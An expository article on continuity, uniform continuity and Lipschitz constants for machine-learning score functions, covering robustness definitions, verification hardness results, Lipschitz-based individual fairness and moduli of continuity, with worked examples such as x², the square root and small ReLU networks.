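# Continuity, uniform continuity and Lipschitz bounds for decision functions in machine learning

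## What continuity, uniform continuity and Lipschitz continuity each promise

Loosely, a function is continuous when small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. This idea has several precise versions, which differ in strength. For a trained machine learning model whose input is an image or a set of sensor readings, the practical question is how far the input can change before the output changes by more than an acceptable amount. Continuity at a point guarantees that some safe distance exists at that point. Uniform continuity guarantees one safe distance for all inputs, and Lipschitz continuity also gives a formula for that distance.

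The question became pressing when researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to change a model's output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, describes alterations too faint to see or hear that still change a classifier's answer or make an object detector fail to locate objects correctly. A proved bound, unlike a test, also covers inputs that nobody tried, which is why people who build and check these systems have gone back to nineteenth-century analysis.

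### Scores, decisions and policies

A classifier for handwritten digits might, for example, take as input a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network turns this list into ten real numbers, one for each digit, and the program reports the digit with the highest score. The score function maps the picture to the ten numbers, and the decision function maps it to the reported digit. Brau and colleagues write F for the score function and f for the decision function, where f(x) is the position of the largest entry in F(x). The definitions below are useful mainly for the score function, because a decision function jumps from one option to another wherever two scores tie for highest, so it cannot be continuous there.

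A controller uses the same two parts repeatedly. Suppose a motorised cart has to keep a pole upright. Many times a second, the controller reads four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing), scores "push left" and "push right", and pushes in the direction with the higher score. A policy is a decision function that a system applies repeatedly in this way, mapping each observed state to an action. Some policies instead return probabilities, such as 70 per cent left and 30 per cent right, and the program picks an action at random with those probabilities.

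### The distance between two inputs

What counts as "a small change" depends on how we measure change. The two most common measures are the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. The Euclidean norm squares the change in each coordinate, adds the squares and takes the square root. The maximum norm takes the largest change in any single coordinate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the field, treats both as p-norms, with p = 2 for the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ for the maximum norm.

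The relative size of two changes to an image can depend a good deal on the norm. Brightening all 784 pixels of the digit by 0.01 moves the image by 0.01 in the maximum norm and by 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. Turning a single black pixel white moves it by 1 in both. The brightening is therefore a hundred times smaller than the single-pixel change in the maximum norm, but less than four times smaller in the Euclidean norm.

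For a list of n numbers, the Euclidean distance is at least the maximum-norm distance and at most √n times as large. A function that is continuous, uniformly continuous or Lipschitz under one of these norms therefore has the same property under the other, but the numerical bounds can differ. For the digit classifier, a safe distance of 0.28 in the Euclidean norm guarantees only 0.01 in the maximum norm, so a distance stated without its norm can be off by a factor of 28.

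Neither norm measures similarity as a person would judge it. Shifting the digit one pixel to the right doesn't change how a person reads it, but it turns many pixels along the edges of the strokes from black to white, so both norms put the shifted picture far from the original. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the choice of an adequate distance an open problem. The cart has a more basic version of this problem. Its four readings come in different units, so a distance between two states is meaningless until somebody decides how many radians of tilt count for as much as one metre of travel.

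### The three definitions

Let ε (epsilon) be the largest output change the user tolerates, and δ (delta) a size of input change that guarantees the output changes by no more than ε. Double bars denote distance in the chosen norm, and a and x are any two inputs in the function's domain, the set of inputs on which it is defined.

| Property | Definition | What δ may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous at every point | For every ε > 0 and every a there is a δ > 0 such that, for every x, ‖x − a‖ ≤ δ implies ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ ε | ε and the point a |
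| Uniformly continuous | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every a and every x, ‖x − a‖ ≤ δ implies ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ ε | ε only |
| Lipschitz continuous | There is a number L such that, for every a and every x, ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ L‖x − a‖ | ε only, with δ = ε/L |

The first two rows contain the same words in a different order. In the first, "every a" comes before "there is a δ", so one may look at the point and then choose a δ to suit it. In the second, the δ has to be on the table before anyone names the point. As the University of Nottingham's *Uniform continuity for functions between subsets of R* puts the difference, the same δ must be valid at all points simultaneously. (Textbooks usually write < where the table has ≤. A function satisfies one version exactly when it satisfies the other.)

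Engineers nearly always have to decide how much input error to accept before they see the inputs. A firm that buys a camera, for example, accepts its noise level before any pictures arrive. A δ that depends on the picture doesn't help the firm choose a camera, although it may help later in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The inequality in the third row gives a δ for every ε, because if the input moves by at most δ = ε/L, the output moves by at most L × ε/L = ε. The textbook section *Uniform continuity* describes the condition graphically for a function of one variable: a straight line through any two points of the graph has a slope no larger than L in size. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lipschitz condition* uses "Lipschitz constant" for the smallest number for which the inequality holds, and L has that meaning here. A larger number also gives a valid δ, but one smaller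 than necessary. An estimate below the true L may give a δ so large that the output can move by more than ε. Zhou and colleagues also treat an underestimate as the worse mistake, and ask for an upper bound that is as tight as possible.

In *De explicatione per series trigonometricas instituenda functionum unius variabilis arbitrariarum* (1864), a study of when trigonometric series converge, Lipschitz required |f(β + δ) − f(β)| to fall below B·δ^α as δ shrinks, for some positive constants B and α. The modern Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1, and the version with a general exponent is now usually named after Otto Hölder.

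Notation varies across the robustness literature, so it helps to check each paper's definitions first. In analysis, δ bounds the change in the input and ε bounds the change in the output. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) reverses them in its definition of "standard robustness", where ε is the radius around the input and δ is the bound on the output. Brau and colleagues also use ε for the input radius, but they use δ for the perturbation added to x. So "robust at ε = 0.1" may describe how much the input can change or how much the output does, which are separate quantities. The symbol for the Lipschitz constant also varies. It is K in the survey by Luo and colleagues and M in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

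### The function x² with a tolerance of 0.1

The squaring function is about as tame as functions get, and it is enough to separate the definitions. Let f(x) = x², take ε = 0.1, and ask for the largest δ that works at a point a ≥ 0. The square grows faster to the right of a than it changes to the left, so the worst input within reach is a + δ. Setting (a + δ)² − a² equal to 0.1 and solving gives

δ = √(a² + 0.1) − a.

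The formula gives a δ of about 0.049 at a = 1, 0.005 at a = 10 and 0.0005 at a = 100. Once a is well above zero, δ is close to 0.05/a, so multiplying a by ten divides δ by about ten.

The function x² is continuous on the line because, for any ε, there is a positive δ at every point. No single δ works for the whole line, because any δ is too large for points far enough to the right. The University of Nottingham note shows the same failure with the points n and n + 1/n. As n grows, the gap between them shrinks to zero, but their squares always differ by 2 + 1/n², which is more than 2. So x² is not uniformly continuous on the line.

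Now cut the domain down to the interval from −10 to 10. For any two points in it,

|x² − a²| = |x − a| × |x + a| ≤ 20 |x − a|,

because neither number exceeds 10 in size. Two points close to 10 bring the ratio as near to 20 as one likes, so L = 20 exactly, and δ = 0.1/20 = 0.005 serves everywhere on the interval. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* does the same calculation on the interval from −3 to 2 and arrives at δ = ε/6, which for ε = 0.1 is about 0.017. Nothing about the function has changed between these cases. Uniform and Lipschitz continuity are properties of a function together with a domain, and someone who quotes a Lipschitz constant without the domain has left out half of the claim.

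Using one δ for the whole interval is conservative at a = 1, where 0.005 is about a tenth of the largest δ that works, 0.049. A local Lipschitz constant, which is the Lipschitz constant of the function restricted to a stated neighbourhood, recovers most of the difference. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the argument above gives a constant of 2.2 instead of 20, so δ = 0.1/2.2, or about 0.045.

The resulting δ must not reach outside the neighbourhood. With a tolerance of ε = 1, the same division gives 1/2.2, about 0.45, but the constant 2.2 is valid only within 0.1 of the point. A δ of 0.45 is in fact too large, since 1.45² exceeds 1² by about 1.1. The largest δ that the bound on this neighbourhood justifies is 0.1.

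The similar term "locally Lipschitz" describes a much weaker condition. Every point must have a neighbourhood on which the function has some finite Lipschitz constant, but those constants need not have a common upper bound. A common bound always exists on a closed interval, as an exercise in *Uniform continuity* asks the student to prove, but not always on an open one. For example, the function 1/x is locally Lipschitz between 0 and 1, but it gets steeper without limit as x approaches 0.

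### Which property implies which

Every Lipschitz function is uniformly continuous, because δ = ε/L works at every point. Every uniformly continuous function is continuous, because a δ that works at all points works at each of them. Neither converse is true. For example, x² is continuous on the whole real line but not uniformly continuous.

The standard counterexample to the first is the square root on the numbers from 0 upwards. Suppose it had a Lipschitz constant K. Comparing a positive x with 0 would give √x ≤ Kx, hence x ≥ 1/K², which fails for every positive x below 1/K². The graph is too steep near 0. But the square root is still uniformly continuous, because |√x − √a| is never more than √|x − a|, so δ = ε² works at every point. For ε = 0.1 that means δ = 0.01. The square root also satisfies Lipschitz's 1864 condition with α = 1/2. A user who needs one δ for the whole domain therefore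 does not strictly need a Lipschitz constant, though it is the most convenient and most common way to get that δ.

### Closed and bounded domains

By the Heine–Cantor theorem, a function that is continuous at every point of a closed and bounded domain is also uniformly continuous on it. "Bounded" means that the domain does not extend to infinity, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary.

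The theorem requires the domain to be both closed and bounded. The function x² is continuous but not uniformly continuous on the whole real line, which is closed but unbounded. The same is true of sin(1/x) on the interval (0, 1], which is bounded but not closed. As x approaches 0, sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster, so points arbitrarily close together can have outputs 2 apart. This example also shows that bounded outputs, such as probabilities, do not guarantee that a continuous model is uniformly continuous.

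Zhou and colleagues point out that in practice a neural network's inputs lie in a bounded region, such as the box in which every coordinate is between −M and M. This box is also closed, so the theorem applies to any continuous network on it. The digit pictures lie in a similar box, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Any continuous score function on that box is therefore uniformly continuous, so for every ε a single δ works for every picture, including pictures nobody has taken.

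The theorem does not give the size of δ, because its proof shows that a δ exists without computing one. The textbook version in *Uniform continuity* supposes that for some ε no single δ works. Then for each n there are two points less than 1/n apart whose outputs differ by at least ε. Because the domain is bounded, some of these pairs get arbitrarily close to a point c, and because the domain is closed, c belongs to it. So there are pairs of points arbitrarily close to c whose outputs differ by at least ε, which contradicts the function's continuity at c.

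The guaranteed δ can be very small. On the interval from 0 to 1, the theorem applies to both x² and x¹⁰⁰⁰, but with ε = 0.1, the largest δ that works across the whole interval is about 0.05 for x² and about 0.0001 for x¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a score function on the digit pictures had a δ of 0.0001 in the maximum norm. Ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Any two different pictures are at least that far apart, so the guarantee would compare each picture only with itself, which makes it true but useless.

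Someone who calls a network Lipschitz without giving a value for the constant L has also said very little about how it will behave when its input changes. According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers (a central component of today's language models), is Lipschitz, but nobody knows the value of L after ordinary training.

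## Stating the robustness requirement

We must specify what δ should guarantee before we can compute it. The requirement that "small input changes must not matter" does not specify how to measure changes in the input and output, at which inputs the guarantee must hold, or whether it should limit the size of the output change, limit its rate, or only keep the final decision the same. Two teams that make these choices differently can both call a network robust even though neither team's property implies the other's.

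### Distances and points

For pictures, researchers usually measure the input change in the maximum norm, so the allowed inputs form a small cube around each picture. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, consider cubes less suitable for sensor readings and use boxes with separate limits for each coordinate. For the cart and pole, such a box might allow an error of one centimetre in position and half a degree in angle. The engineer still has to decide how the units compare, but does so by naming tolerances, which is easier than converting radians into metres. (Distances between texts are harder to define, and come up later with functions that have no usable Lipschitz constant.)

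An output tolerance ε on raw scores means little to someone who doesn't know their usual range. Multiplying all ten digit scores by 100 never changes the reported digit, but it makes every change in the scores a hundred times larger. Probabilities, by contrast, always lie between 0 and 1. Classifiers commonly get them from a softmax layer, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 on the probabilities, in the maximum norm, allows each class's probability to move by at most ten percentage points.

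The guarantee may have to hold around each picture in a test set, throughout a stated region, or on the whole domain. Test sets are the usual choice for pictures, because nobody can say exactly which points of the 784-dimensional box look like digits. Checking around each test picture guarantees nothing about a new picture that lies further than δ from every picture in the set.

In control problems, engineers can often describe the region of inputs directly. ACAS Xu, a system of neural networks that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, is a standard test case for verification. As Flinkow and colleagues describe it, one of its requirements is that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the unmanned aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. This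 requirement involves no reference input or ε.

### Four definitions of robustness

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* distinguishes four requirements. In the table, a is the reference input, y is its correct class, F(x) is the list of scores and F_y(x) is the score of class y. The letters ε and δ keep their earlier meanings, which are the reverse of the paper's.

| Requirement | What must hold for every x with ‖x − a‖ ≤ δ |
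|---|---|
| Classification robustness | y has the highest score in F(x) |
| Strong classification robustness | F_y(x) ≥ η, for a fixed threshold η |
| Standard robustness | ‖F(x) − F(a)‖ ≤ ε |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖F(x) − F(a)‖ ≤ L‖x − a‖ |

Both classification requirements refer to the correct label. A network that misclassifies the input a fails classification robustness however small δ is, and it also fails the strong form if the correct class scores below η at a. Standard and Lipschitz robustness only limit how much the network's scores change between inputs, so a network that gives every picture the same ten scores satisfies both but is useless as a classifier.

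Strong classification robustness is designed for training. Training adjusts a network by following gradients, but the choice of the highest-scoring class jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. DL2, a method for turning logical conditions into training penalties, therefore replaces this choice with a threshold of 0.52 on the score of the correct class.

Standard robustness is the condition inside the definition of continuity, with ε and δ each fixed at one value. Continuity requires a δ for every ε, however small, so a function that jumps by 0.05 at a point a is discontinuous there but can still be standard-robust with ε = 0.1.

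A requirement that the decision stay the same within δ of an input can't sensibly apply at every point of the domain. If it did, one could turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 in steps smaller than δ, and the decision would never change. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes one exception, in which the scores of two classes tie throughout a strip between them, so that either answer is acceptable there. Wurm considers such functions very artificial, although a classifier that may abstain can create a similar strip on purpose. Standard and Lipschitz robustness can hold everywhere because they let the scores change gradually from one class to the other.

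### Which requirement implies which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L on radius δ implies standard robustness with ε = Lδ on the same radius, because L‖x − a‖ is at most Lδ there. The Lipschitz condition is also stricter inside the ball, since its bound shrinks in proportion to the distance from a, whereas the standard form allows the full ε arbitrarily close to a.

The 2021 paper claims that the converse fails, since some standard-robust models are not Lipschitz-robust for any L. Its reason is that one can always bring x close enough to a to break the inequality. The claim is right for functions in general. At a = 0 with δ = 0.01, for example, the square root changes by at most 0.1, so it is standard-robust with ε = 0.1, but no L works because its graph becomes arbitrarily steep near 0. The paper's reason is incomplete, though, because bringing x closer to a also shrinks the right side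 of the inequality. The inequality breaks only if the left side shrinks more slowly, as it does for the square root.

The left side can't do that for the networks in the paper's experiments, which consist mainly of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each, so it has a steepest slope, which gives a finite L. Every ReLU network is therefore Lipschitz-robust for some L, whatever ε and δ are.

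The converse fails for ReLU networks only when somebody fixes L in advance. Take the one-input network

F(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1),

which is 0 up to x = 0, climbs steeply to 0.1 at x = 0.0001 and stays there. At a = 0 it is standard-robust with ε = 0.1 on any radius. For L = 10 it fails badly, because at x = 0.0001 the output has changed by 0.1, a hundred times what that L allows. With L = 1000 it passes. Since a real requirement always names a number, this weaker version of the claim is the one that matters to an engineer.

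Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because every other class then has a probability below 0.5. The implication fails at η = 0.4, since the correct class could have probability 0.45 and another class 0.5.

Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. The 2021 paper shows this with an image that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51 per cent. Suppose ε is 0.1. If a perturbation lowers the probability to 49 per cent and the answer becomes 9, the network violates classification robustness, although the probability has changed by only 0.02, which is within ε. If the perturbation raises the probability to 91 per cent, the answer stays 7, but the change is four times ε and violates standard robustness. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*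 calls the standard form "ε-δ-robustness" and presents it as a way to avoid misclassifying images when a few pixels change.

 This 2026 paper's definition serves that purpose only where the highest score leads the others by enough, which the definition itself doesn't require.

Lipschitz robustness at a point a is also weaker than having a local Lipschitz constant around a. Wurm gives the example of a function equal to x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. Moving from 0 to any x changes the output by at most |x|, so the function is Lipschitz-robust at 0 with L = 1 for any radius, yet it is discontinuous everywhere else. The definition limits only how much the output can differ between a and each nearby x, whereas a local Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of points in the neighbourhood. For two inputs within δ of a, Lipschitz robustness at a guarantees only that their outputs differ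 by at most 2Lδ, however close together the inputs are. The difference disappears if the requirement holds at every a.

### Training for one requirement and proving another

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* tested whether training for one requirement helps to prove another. The researchers trained two-layer networks, with only 30 neurons in the first layer, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), using ten classes for each. During training, they added a penalty whenever a search near a training picture found a violation of the chosen requirement. They then ran Marabou, a program that tries to prove a condition for all inputs in a region or find a counterexample. They used the maximum norm with δ = 0.1, ε = 10 and L = 10, and limited the scores to between −100 and 100.

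The table gives the percentage of 200 test images on which each requirement held, with Fashion-MNIST before the slash and GTSRB after it.

| Trained for | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 / 3.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
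| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 / 4.5 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Training for the Lipschitz form produced standard robustness on nearly every image, and the paper recommends training for the stronger property to prove the weaker one. The choice of parameters may explain part of the gain. With δ = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz form allows the scores to change by at most 1, while the standard form with ε = 10 allows ten times as much. The Lipschitz-trained networks were therefore trained to a much stricter limit than the standard test required. Setting L = 100 would have made the comparison fairer, because both forms would then allow a change of up to 10.

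The zeros in the last column apply only to L = 10, since each of these networks has a finite Lipschitz constant. They may also partly reflect the tool, because the paper concludes that verifying Lipschitz robustness was not yet feasible with verifiers such as Marabou. A score above 0.5 must be the highest if the scores are probabilities, but these networks returned scores between −100 and 100, which helps explain the poor results of strong classification training.

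This 2021 experiment was small. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone to be Lipschitz-robust with L = 0.3 when the drone is close to its planned path. They tested it with an attack, which searches for the worst perturbation. The attack found violations at every test point for the ordinary network, but at only about 6 per cent of them after the most successful training. The controller's typical error rose from about 3 to 18 per cent of its output range. An attack can miss violations, so this result does not prove that the controller meets the requirement at the other 94 per cent of points.

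A network can withstand attacks on far more images than a verifier can prove robust. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compared several ways of turning requirements into training penalties, using handwritten digits. For classification robustness with δ = 0.2, one method produced networks on which attacks failed for 94.7 per cent of images, but the verifier Marabou proved the requirement for none of the images it checked and left only 0.4 per cent undecided. For strong classification robustness with δ = 0.1, Marabou proved the requirement for 93.4 per cent of images under the two best methods and 2.0 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

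### How hard the requirements are to check

Wurm studied how the effort of checking robustness grows with the size of the network. For ReLU networks and the maximum norm, checking classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness at a given point is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule violations out in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

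To confirm a violation quickly, one needs a list of which neurons output 0, which pass their input on, and which output condition fails. This list reduces the network to a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently determine whether they have a solution. However, the number of possible lists can be very large. The 30 neurons in the 2021 experiment have 2³⁰ on-off patterns, about a billion, although a good verifier can rule out most of them without checking each one.

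Wurm proves the hardness by turning a logical formula into a network. If the formula has n clauses, the network's output is 0 at the centre of the input box and reaches n if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If no assignment does, the output never exceeds n − 1. A quick way to check whether the output can change by more than n − ½ would therefore also be a quick way to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

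By this measure, the Lipschitz form at a point is no harder to check than the standard form, although in the 2021 experiment the standard form was proved for up to 100 per cent of images and the Lipschitz form for none. Checking the standard form is still co-NP-complete when it must hold at every point, and checking the Lipschitz form at every point is at least as hard.

The difficulty of these checks also depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs, but a Euclidean ball is round, so the argument that violations can be confirmed quickly fails. Wurm places the resulting problems in a range that is presumably even harder. For the sum norm, which adds up the changes in all coordinates, it remains open whether the Lipschitz form is co-NP-complete. In the maximum and sum norms, all these checks become easy for a network whose neurons compute only linear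 functions, but such a network is itself a linear function.

Restricting ReLU networks to simple designs doesn't make them much easier to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking an output condition for every input in a region remains co-NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. When a network with one hidden layer has a convex output, its minimum is easy to find, but deciding whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is still NP-complete (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, 2026). Even approximating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), because any such approximation would reveal whether the constant is zero, which is already hard to decide.

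These results describe the worst case, but Marabou settled many of the digit images within 30 seconds each. An engineer who worries about noise rather than an adversary can also relax the requirement. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) allow a chosen share ε of the inputs around the point a to receive the wrong class. Deciding exactly whether a network meets this relaxed requirement is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Random sampling, however, can answer the question with a chosen probability of error in time polynomial in the size of the network. A region that meets the relaxed requirement may still contain adversarial examples, which an attacker could look for.

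### Individual fairness

In most work on robustness, a Lipschitz bound is a means of keeping an answer stable. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, make it the requirement itself. They hold that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and they consider classifiers that assign each person x a probability for every outcome, written M(x). Their condition for every two people x and y is

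D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the people are for the task at hand and D measures how different their chances are. This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1. One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities. With only two outcomes, such as admission and rejection, that is simply the difference in the chance of admission.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, illustrates the condition with two applicants to a college. They have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. The distance d ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. If the classifier admits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7, the probabilities differ by 0.2, but the condition allows a difference of at most 0.01.

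The probabilities are essential because two yes-or-no answers are either the same or at distance 1. A classifier that gave only such answers would have to treat any two people less than 1 apart identically. Fleisher reports a related complaint from legal theory, that a rule of this kind forbids sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. A chance of admission that rises gradually with an applicant's grades can satisfy the condition.

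Dwork and colleagues use linear programming to find the most useful classifier that meets the condition for a finite set of people. A classifier that gives everyone the same chances always meets it, because the left side is then zero. Fleisher objects that a college can therefore satisfy the condition by rejecting every applicant, though a capable applicant can still complain of unfair treatment.

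Two people and their probabilities are enough to demonstrate a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should be demonstrable with finite evidence of this kind. But the evidence convinces only those who accept d. If d counted family wealth and put the two applicants 0.2 apart, the same classifier would pass. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

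Fleisher doubts that this is enough. Leaving wealth out of d presupposes that counting it would be unfair, so the condition can't also serve as the definition of fairness. Asking people to judge who is similar risks building their biases into the distance. And if the relevant values have no common scale, no single number can express how similar two applicants are. Fleisher would keep the method as one tool among several.

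The Lipschitz form is still widely used. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, gives a version with an adjustable constant L. This adds no new freedom in principle, because doubling L has the same effect as doubling every distance. In practice, auditors often also set a radius δ within which two people count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) attributes much of the inconsistency between such audits to δ, which most existing work leaves under-specified or dependent on the method while focusing on improving the distance.

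## Computing the delta that a given epsilon allows

The Heine–Cantor theorem guarantees a δ for every ε on the box of digit pictures, but that δ may be too small to use. To find its size, it helps to know the modulus of continuity, a function of t that gives the most the output can change when the input moves by at most a distance t.

### The modulus of continuity

The modulus of continuity of a function f is

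ω(t) = the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ t.

If there is no largest value, ω(t) is the smallest number that no pair's value exceeds. Dölz and Multerer (2025), in *Data-intrinsic approximation in metric spaces*, credit the idea to Henri Lebesgue.

A distance δ works for a tolerance ε exactly when any two inputs within δ of each other have outputs within ε of each other, that is, when ω(δ) ≤ ε. A larger δ includes every pair that a smaller one does, so ω never decreases as δ grows. If a distance works, every smaller distance therefore works too, and the best uniform δ is the largest one with ω(δ) ≤ ε.

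For x² on the interval from −10 to 10, two points at distance t have squares that differ by at most ω(t) = 100 − (10 − t)² = 20t − t² for t up to 10, with the maximum reached at 10 and 10 − t. With ε = 0.1, the largest δ is 10 − √99.9, which exceeds the Lipschitz bound of 0.1/20 = 0.005 by only about 0.000001. With ε = 50, the largest δ is 10 − √50, or about 2.93, while the Lipschitz bound is 50/20 = 2.5.

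Suppose the domain is closed and bounded, and also convex, so that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Then ω is continuous for any continuous f, so a largest t exists unless every t works. The function ω also satisfies ω(s + t) ≤ ω(s) + ω(t), because a move of length s + t splits into a move of length s and one of length t. Hence ω(2δ) ≤ 2ω(δ), so doubling the tolerance at least doubles the best δ, and halving the tolerance cuts it to half or less, possibly far less.

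### Formulas for δ

Few functions have a modulus ω that can be written down exactly. An upper bound on ω is enough to find a valid δ, though perhaps not the largest one. Dölz and Multerer note that some authors call any suitable upper bound a modulus of continuity and call ω itself the optimal one.

A Lipschitz function satisfies ω(t) ≤ Lt, which gives δ = ε/L. On a graph of ω, the line Lt is the lowest line through the origin that stays on or above the curve, so L is the largest slope ω(t)/t, or the limit these slopes approach if none is largest.

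A Hölder condition allows a curve in place of the line. It requires ω(t) ≤ C·t^α for some constant C > 0 and an exponent α between 0 and 1. Solving C·t^α = ε for t gives

δ = (ε/C)^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is the Lipschitz formula. For the square root, C = 1 and α = 1/2, so it gives δ = ε², as before. The exponent determines how quickly δ shrinks with the tolerance ε. Dividing ε by ten divides δ by ten for α = 1, by a hundred for α = 1/2, and by ten thousand for α = 1/4, which is the exponent for the fourth root.

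Some uniformly continuous functions satisfy no Hölder condition. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, give the example f(x) = 1/|log x − 2| on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0) = 0 and log the natural logarithm. The function rises from 0 to 0.5 and gets less steep as x increases. The largest change over a distance t is therefore the change from 0 to t, so ω(t) = f(t) = 1/(2 − log t). Setting this equal to ε gives δ = e^(2 − 1/ε).

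No Hölder bound holds here, because for every exponent α, t^α × (2 − log t) tends to 0 as t shrinks to 0. Therefore C·t^α is smaller than f(t) when t is close enough to 0.

| Function | Formula for δ | δ for ε = 0.1 | δ for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function with L = 10 | ε/10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| √x on [0, 1] | ε² | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1/\|log x − 2\| on [0, 1] | e^(2 − 1/ε) | about 0.0003 | about 3·10⁻⁴³ |

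The last entry is too small to use, since computers usually store numbers near 1 with a spacing of roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Yet the function is uniformly continuous, and its outputs never exceed 0.5.

In this example, only the inputs near 0 make δ so small. On the interval from 0.01 to 1, the same function has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.3, and the best δ for ε = 0.01 is about 0.005. Removing one hundredth of the domain makes δ larger by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. It is therefore worth checking whether the system will ever receive inputs near 0 before looking for a better bound.

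### Large tolerances

A Lipschitz constant can also make δ much smaller than necessary. Dölz and colleagues illustrate this with tanh, an S-shaped function rising from −1 to 1 that some neural networks apply in their neurons. On the interval from −100 to 100, its Lipschitz constant is 1 because its slope is 1 at 0 and smaller everywhere else.

The largest change in tanh over a distance t occurs when the two inputs are −t/2 and t/2, so ω(t) = 2 tanh(t/2). For ε = 0.1, the best δ is about 0.1001, and the Lipschitz formula gives 0.1, which is almost as large. For ε = 1.9, the formula gives 1.9, but solving 2 tanh(t/2) = 1.9 gives t = log 39, or about 3.66. For ε = 2, the formula gives 2, but any two inputs in the interval satisfy the tolerance, even those 200 apart.

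The bound Lt keeps growing with the distance t even when the function's outputs have a limited range. If no two outputs differ by more than B, then ω(t) is at most the smaller of Lt and B, so a tolerance of B or more is met at every distance. For tolerances below B, the cap does not change the allowed delta. The Lipschitz constant alone is therefore most conservative when the user can accept a change comparable to the whole output range.

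### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant must account for the steepest part of the function, even when the input of interest is far from it. The ReLU network F(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1) from the comparison of robustness requirements is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.0001 and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1000, so for ε = 0.05 the global formula gives δ = 0.00005. But the function is constant within 0.01 of a = −0.01, so δ = 0.01 is safe there, 200 times the global value.

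As before, δ must not reach outside the neighbourhood. The point x = 0.0001 is only 0.0101 away from a, and its output differs by 0.1, twice the tolerance. If L_R is the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R around a, the valid rule is

δ = the smaller of ε/L_R and R.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains the bound with a picture of a function with one input and one output. Two lines pass through the point (a, f(a)) with slopes L_R and −L_R. Within the ball, the graph must stay in the double cone between the lines, but outside the ball it may leave the cone.

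*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves this kind of bound for the difference between two class scores. The proof holds for every radius R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest δ. Increasing R raises the cap on δ, but may also bring steeper parts of the function into the ball and lower ε/L_R. The best choice is the R that equals ε/L_R.

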